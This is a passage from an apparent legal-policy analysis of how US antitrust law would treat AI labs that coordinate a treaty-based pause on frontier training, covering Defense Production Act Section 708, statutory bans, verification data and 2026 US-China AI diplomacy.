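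Neither the draft nor its commentary mentions antitrust or competition law. This omission hardly matters for the ban itself, because a lab that obeys a statute needs no exemption. It matters more for what companies might do together. For example, the draft gives governments 120 days to gather every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities, and cloud companies that divided up this work among themselves would want an antitrust defence.

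In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the ceiling immediately, but the change would last more than thirty days only if the American and Chinese members of the executive council approved it. An American court might not treat the new number as law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that judges could not enforce a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on how much of a restricted pesticide countries could still use. If the technical body lowered the ceiling to 10^23, an American lab that followed it before the US government changed its own rules would be acting voluntarily. This would pose no antitrust problem if the lab decided alone, but it would if the lab first checked that its rivals would do the same.

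### Four routes for the American labs

Congress could ban runs above the ceiling, which is simpler, or require a licence for them. Under a licensing law, an agency might allow some runs, so labs could still compete over large runs. If the two American labs agreed not to apply for licences, the law would not have stopped their runs, and their position would be close to version A. Under a ban, the customers would struggle to show that they lost a model that no lab could lawfully have trained.

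Alternatively, Congress could leave the pause voluntary and give the labs express immunity for a defined agreement, as it did for oil companies under the International Energy Agency's programme. The act would have to mention state antitrust law, because the Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that federal antitrust law does not displace state antitrust statutes. Courts also read exemptions narrowly, so a lab that went beyond the defined agreement would lose its protection. Immunity would not oblige anyone to pause, so a lab could leave the agreement when its next model was ready, and a new lab would not be part of it.

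Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers a form of immunity. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War, and Section 708 lets companies coordinate for national defence under government supervision. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The president, or a senior official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it.
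2. The official consults the companies and helps them draw up a voluntary agreement. Meetings need advance notice and a government chair, and the government keeps a full transcript.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
4. The agreement lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it.

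A company that follows the approved agreement has a defence to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It loses the defence if the plaintiff proves that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

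Whether Section 708 could cover a training pause is uncertain. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and an official could argue that dangerous models threaten both. But companies have used such agreements mainly to produce or move more of something the country needed, and a pause would do the opposite. Judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the customers could ask a court to decide what "national defence" covers. Including two Chinese labs in an agreement for America's defence would be even more unusual, though the American labs could make one between themselves while China dealt with its own. Still, Section 708 is the only one of the four routes that could stop private lawsuits without a new act of Congress.

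| Route | What it protects | Does it bind state attorneys general and private plaintiffs? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban or licence | Each lab's obedience to the law | Yes, for conduct the statute requires | Congress does not act, or labs agree to more than the law demands |
| Express immunity | A defined agreement and the steps to carry it out | Yes, if the act covers state law and private suits | A lab breaks a condition or leaves the pause |
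| Section 708 | An approved voluntary agreement | Yes, as a defence the company must prove | Officials refuse approval, or a court rejects the link to national defence |
| Executive agreement alone | Very little; possibly some protection from state law | Not under federal antitrust law | A customer files a Section 1 claim |

The customers could not use an executive agreement as proof that the labs conspired, because it is a deal between two presidents, not between companies. The antitrust risk arises if the labs respond to it by promising one another to comply.

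Critics of an antitrust waiver for AI companies object mainly to letting competitors make decisions together with legal immunity. A ban avoids much of that objection because officials make the decision. It also requires the labs to pause, which immunity cannot do. But a ban protects the labs from antitrust liability only for complying with it, and they may also need to talk to each other about inspections and security. The best statute for version C would combine a ban with a narrow defence for those discussions, under conditions like the ones in Section 708.

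### The months between signature and statute

Congress has been slow to implement the treaties that Scher and colleagues cite. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate didn't consent until April 1997, and the implementing act passed in October 1998, more than five years after the signing. The Montreal Protocol was agreed in September 1987, and the Clean Air Act amendments that implement it became law in November 1990, more than three years later. The Environmental Protection Agency could start regulating under the protocol in 1988 because an older part of the Clean Air Act already gave it the power. No existing statute clearly lets an agency cap training runs. If Congress took as long as it did with either treaty, a twelve-month pause would end before the implementing law passed.

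Suppose the governments sign in March and the American statute takes effect in December. If the two American labs promise each other in March to start the pause immediately, they could not claim that the law required it for the first nine months. If their customers prove losses of $50 million a month over that period, the labs would owe $1.35 billion after trebling. The statute would not remove this liability unless Congress made its protection retroactive, as it did for the foreign steelmakers in Section 607.

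A lab could still stop early on its own. Large training runs take months, so a lab that expected a ban in December would have a good business reason not to start a run in September that it might have to abandon. If both labs reasoned this way without discussing it, a court should see parallel decisions rather than a conspiracy. The labs could also lobby Congress together for an earlier date.

Governments could avoid most of the problem by agreeing that no country's cap begins until all of them have passed their statutes. But every lab would then know when the caps were coming and might rush to finish its largest training run first. A Section 708 agreement might cover the period before the caps begin, if officials could approve one in time.

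### Labs and countries outside the treaty

Now suppose a sixth lab, in a country that refused to sign, has nearly caught up with the other five and promises them that it will respect the ceiling. Because no law requires it to do so, its position is the same as in version A. The other five would be at risk too, because they would have agreed with a competitor to limit its output. Offering the sixth lab money or access to their models in return would increase the risk.

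Governments can pressure such a lab with much less legal difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, they would normally block AI chip sales to countries outside the treaty, and as a last resort they could sabotage or destroy the hardware. A chipmaker that withholds chips because it cannot get an export licence is obeying the law. But the draft would still let outsiders rent chips remotely in member countries, under supervision. If American cloud companies agreed not to rent to the sixth lab, the lab could call that a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se.

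An American lab might also move its training to the country that stayed out. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the implementing act should expressly cover American companies' training abroad. If it did not, an agreement between the two American labs not to move their training would be a private restraint.

The foreign labs inside the treaty would be in a stronger position than in version B. Each could cite a published statute from its own country to support a compulsion defence, and a treaty that called for the pause would probably also favour dismissal on comity grounds.

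### Promises and data that go beyond the treaty

If the five labs agreed to stay below half the legal ceiling as a margin of safety, the statute would not protect that stricter agreement, and neither would an order from Beijing in version B. Each lab can choose a lower limit on its own, and all of them can ask the regulator to lower the ceiling for everyone.

The same danger arises with exceptions. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could authorise larger runs for safe uses such as medical technology. If two labs agreed that one would apply for medicine and the other for self-driving cars, they would be dividing a market between them. The treaty's permission for each project would not excuse that agreement.

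Verification produces the most sensitive information. In the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run of intermediate size hands over all its training code, gives supervised access to its training data and estimates the run's size. Inspectors may not take data out of the building, and the technical body must protect commercial secrets, though it gives the American and Chinese governments everything it receives. The draft does not name rival labs as recipients. That is the right design for antitrust purposes, because a company making a legally required report to an inspector is not exchanging information with a competitor.

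But the draft does not say whether a government may pass what it learns to its own labs. If one did, the lab whose plans leaked would worry first about its trade secrets. Its customers might also claim that the labs were using the inspector to coordinate, though they would need evidence of an agreement. An American statute could reduce the risk by making disclosure to competitors a crime and having the inspector report violations only to governments. In the example pause, the inspector tells all five labs when one of them breaks the limit. That is useful when the labs enforce the pause themselves, but in version C governments enforce it. If labs exchanged their training plans directly to save time, they would have no protection, because courts can find that exchanging sensitive information with rivals is itself unlawful.

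### How near is such a treaty?

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither government promised to limit training. Citing the White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that the two sides would meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

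Trump ruled out a slowdown the same weekend. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a treaty, since the country in the lead gives up more under a cap that binds both.

Beijing's position is less clear. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* took this as a rejection of calls to slow down. But the quoted words do not mention a slowdown, and Amodei also asked Washington in the essay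 to keep advanced chips away from China, which Beijing would have opposed in any case. The Los Angeles Times also quoted Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. China might want those restrictions lifted in exchange for a pause.

China has shown more interest than the United States in international institutions. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in November 2025 that Xi had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that could set governance rules, while the United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies. But an organisation that promotes access to AI is very different from one that limits training, and Beijing has not proposed a cap.

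The next round of talks had modest aims. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected.

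Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, the US and Chinese governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

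Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither an unwritten understanding about weapons nor the September fact sheet could help a lab in an antitrust case.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in stages. In the second stage, governments set up a secure channel between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. They negotiate a training cap in the third stage and reach the treaty in the fourth. By late November 2026 the US and China had agreed to build the channel but had not agreed to give notice of training runs. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech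 disputes linger*.

Congress does not have to wait for a treaty. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A statute passed without a treaty would protect American labs from antitrust claims just as well as one that implemented a treaty. But it would not stop Chinese labs, so critics could still object that a pause by the United States alone lets China win, and any promise between American and Chinese labs would still be a private one.
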